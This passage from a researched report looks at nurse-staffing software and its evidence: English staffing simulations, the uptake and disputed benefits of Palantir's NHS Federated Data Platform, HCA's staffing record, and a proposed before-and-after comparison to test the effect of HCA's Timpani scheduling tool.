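*Beyond ratios* (Griffiths, Saville and colleagues, 2021) then estimated the effects on cost and deaths at three of the hospitals. The understaffing column counts each patient on each shift, and a ward was understaffed if it was missing more than 15% of the hours it needed. Costs and deaths in the table are relative to the average plan.

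| Staff scheduled in advance | Understaffed | Overstaffed | Staff costs | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% of average demand | 65% | Under 1% | 10.8% lower | 8.3% higher |
| Average demand | 32% | 4% | – | – |
| Enough for 90% of days | 21% | Just under 10% | 5.5% higher | 4.5% lower |

Even the usual method left wards short of nurses about a third of the time. Moving nurses between wards hardly helped, because there is rarely one to spare when most wards have only just enough. Borrowed staff worked less than 1% of all hours under every plan.

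The 80% plan was cheaper mainly because many shifts stayed unfilled. When the researchers assumed an unlimited supply of temporary staff, the saving shrank to 1.6%.

These death figures are estimates, because the researchers took the link between staffing and mortality from earlier work at one hospital. Griffiths and Saville also worked on both of the large English analyses and the Japanese study, so this research comes from a fairly small group of people.

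The simulations support the nurses' fear of a "skeleton crew", because even software that correctly identifies a short-staffed ward can't help if no nurse is free to go there. But the simulations didn't test forecasts made weeks ahead. If Timpani can predict which days will be busy, HCA could move nurses' shifts from quiet days to busy ones and have fewer short-staffed shifts without hiring anyone. Griffiths and colleagues cite another model in which staffing based on hourly patient forecasts was more efficient than fixed staffing, though the gains were mostly modest. HCA hasn't said whether Timpani schedules for the average forecast or adds a margin for busier days.

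### England's Palantir platform

England has much more public information about Palantir's hospital software than the United States does. Its National Health Service (NHS) uses a version of Foundry called the Federated Data Platform. According to Powell's *What's happening with the NHS Federated Data Platform?* (2026), a Palantir-led group of companies won the contract in November 2023 and began work in March 2024. The main products help hospitals manage waiting lists, operating theatres, cancer care and discharges. None of them builds nurse schedules, so the English results are more useful for judging Palantir's bed and discharge tools than for judging Timpani.

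Use of the platform has grown quickly. Popular Democracy and American Friends Service Committee cite a report that fewer than a quarter of trusts were actively using it at the end of 2024. By the end of May 2026 it was live at 139 trusts, according to NHS England's *NHS Federated Data Platform uptake and benefits* (2026). That is about two-thirds of the 205 hospital providers a minister counted in Parallel Parliament's *NHS Trusts* (2026). Individual products have spread less. At the end of March, only 25 trusts were benefiting from OPTICA, the discharge tool.

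The platform may be "live" at a trust without anyone on a ward using it. In November, 29 trusts officially listed as benefiting from the platform told the Guardian that they did not use it (Stanciuc, 2026, *Palantir NHS data platform unused at 29 trusts listed as benefiting*). This may be partly because NHS England also counts benefits from back-office tools for analysing and submitting data, which a trust's analysts could be using even if its doctors and nurses have never seen the platform.

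According to official figures, trusts using OPTICA cut the average number of days patients waited in hospital after they were fit to leave by 13.6% for those who stayed more than a week and 15.3% for those who stayed at least three weeks. Trusts with the theatre tool treated 111,589 additional patients. But these figures compare hospitals with their own earlier performance. English hospitals were trying to reduce long waiting lists throughout this period, so many would have done more operations anyway.

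Critics have found large differences between hospitals. Digital Health's *FT analysis suggests FDP benefits are very uneven* reports that a few hospitals account for much of the improvement in waiting lists. *NHS trusts operating on fewer patients with Palantir FDP, warns Foxglove* (Adshead, 2026) cites figures from the campaign group Foxglove showing that about 30% of hospitals using the scheduling tools carried out fewer procedures than before. Installing the software therefore doesn't guarantee more operations, but the software may not have caused the declines, since a closed theatre or a few missing surgeons could have the same effect.

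Foxglove calls the official statistics unreliable in *The reality of Palantir's work with the NHS* (Hegarty, 2026) and says the national statistics watchdog has criticised ministers' claims. By contrast, *NHS data counters claims* (Koopman, 2026) reported NHS figures showing that the software had cut delays by up to 28%. That figure is the best result, about twice the average reduction NHS England gives for OPTICA.

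The most careful result so far comes from one hospital trust, Chelsea and Westminster in London. Researchers at Imperial College London estimated how much the trust would have used its operating theatres without the software. According to NHS England's *Measuring the impact*, actual use in 2022 was 5.7% higher than that estimate. The gain is believable, but an early adopter with enthusiastic staff may do better than later adopters.

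A team from Imperial College London is now evaluating the whole platform. Under its plan, *The NHS Federated Data Platform Evaluation Strategy* (2026), the researchers will track each trust's results before and after it adopted a product, then combine the results across trusts. Where the data allow, they will also compare these trusts with similar ones that don't have the product. They will deliberately include places where the rollout was slow and fix their main choices before looking at the outcomes, which makes it harder to select only flattering results.

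The evaluation's final report is due in April 2029, too late to inform the government's next choice of supplier. According to EveryDoctor's *Palantir and the NHS*, a minister told Parliament on November 16, 2026, that the government would extend the contract to March 2029 while it looks for a supplier for the period afterwards. Earlier findings could still influence that choice if the team publishes them in time.

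### HCA's staffing record before Timpani

HCA's nurses complained about short staffing well before the company began working with Palantir in January 2023. Nurses at its Riverside Community Hospital in California went on strike for ten days in the summer of 2020, with staffing among their main grievances. That September, nurses at Mission Hospital in Asheville voted to join National Nurses United. Many said staffing had worsened since HCA bought the hospital in 2019.

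North Carolina's attorney general sued HCA in December 2023 over emergency and cancer care at Mission. In early 2024, after inspectors examined cases from 2022 and 2023, federal regulators found that conditions at the hospital put patients in "immediate jeopardy", Medicare's gravest finding. Mission says it still doesn't use Timpani, so the tool can't have caused these problems.

Timpani can't have caused shortages that began before it existed, but it could help prolong them. Suppose a manager used to schedule one nurse more than the target because somebody usually called in sick. A program that fills the target exactly would remove that spare nurse, and the unit would be short more often even though nobody had lowered the target. It's also possible that a hospital's existing shortages would have been worse without Timpani. Strikes and inspections show that staffing was a problem, but they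 don't provide the regular measurements needed to tell these possibilities apart.

### A comparison that would test the union's claim

HCA introduced Timpani in stages, which makes a fair test possible. Researchers could measure nursing hours per patient day at each hospital before and after it adopted the tool, and compare the change with HCA hospitals that were still waiting. The calculation is

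effect of Timpani = change at hospitals that adopted it − change at hospitals still waiting.

In this invented example, both groups start with six hours of nursing per patient day:

| HCA hospitals | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| With Timpani | 6.0 | 6.2 | +0.2 |
| Still waiting | 6.0 | 6.5 | +0.5 |

Nursing time rose by 0.2 hours per patient per day at the hospitals using Timpani and by 0.5 hours at the waiting hospitals, so the estimated effect of Timpani is 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3 hours. On a unit with 24 patients, that is 7.2 fewer hours of nursing a day, or more than half of a 12-hour shift. A before-and-after comparison of the Timpani hospitals alone would be misleading because 2022 was an unusually bad year for staffing, and almost any tool introduced in 2023 would have appeared to improve it.

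The comparison would work best unit by unit, adjusted for how sick the patients were. HCA may have begun with its best-run hospitals, so researchers should also check that both groups were following similar trends beforehand, and they should record the staffing target separately from the hours worked. If hours fell because HCA lowered the target when a unit adopted Timpani, the cause was a management decision. If the target stayed the same but more shifts fell short of it, the forecasts and the schedule generator would be likelier causes.

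Average hours per patient day might also stay the same even if Timpani reduced dangerously short shifts by moving nurses from quiet days to busy ones. The researchers should therefore count shifts that were understaffed by more than 15%, as the English simulations did, along with overtime, agency use and turnover.

HCA's payroll, scheduling and admissions records contain nearly everything needed for this test. HCA could still run it after every hospital has adopted Timpani, because the old records will cover the period when some hospitals were still waiting for it. At hospitals with a union, federal labour law generally requires HCA to give nurses' representatives the information they need for bargaining, which may include staffing records, but it doesn't require HCA to publish those records.

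No federal rule requires hospitals to publish each unit's daily nursing hours, although nursing homes must report daily staffing and Medicare publishes the figures. Japanese hospitals must send the government nurse rosters for every ward, according to Morioka and colleagues.

Some less detailed American data are public. California publishes yearly nursing hours and patient days by hospital department, but HCA has only a few hospitals there. Every three years, Medicare collects and publishes the total paid hours of registered nurses at most acute hospitals. One survey covers 2022, the year before Timpani, and the next covers 2025, when nearly 100 HCA hospitals had the tool. Outsiders could combine these hours with patient days from Medicare's public cost reports to make a rough version of the comparison. The totals mix inpatient and outpatient nurses and aren't broken down by shift, so only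 a fairly large change would show up. Researchers would also need to know which hospitals adopted Timpani and when, and HCA hasn't published that list.
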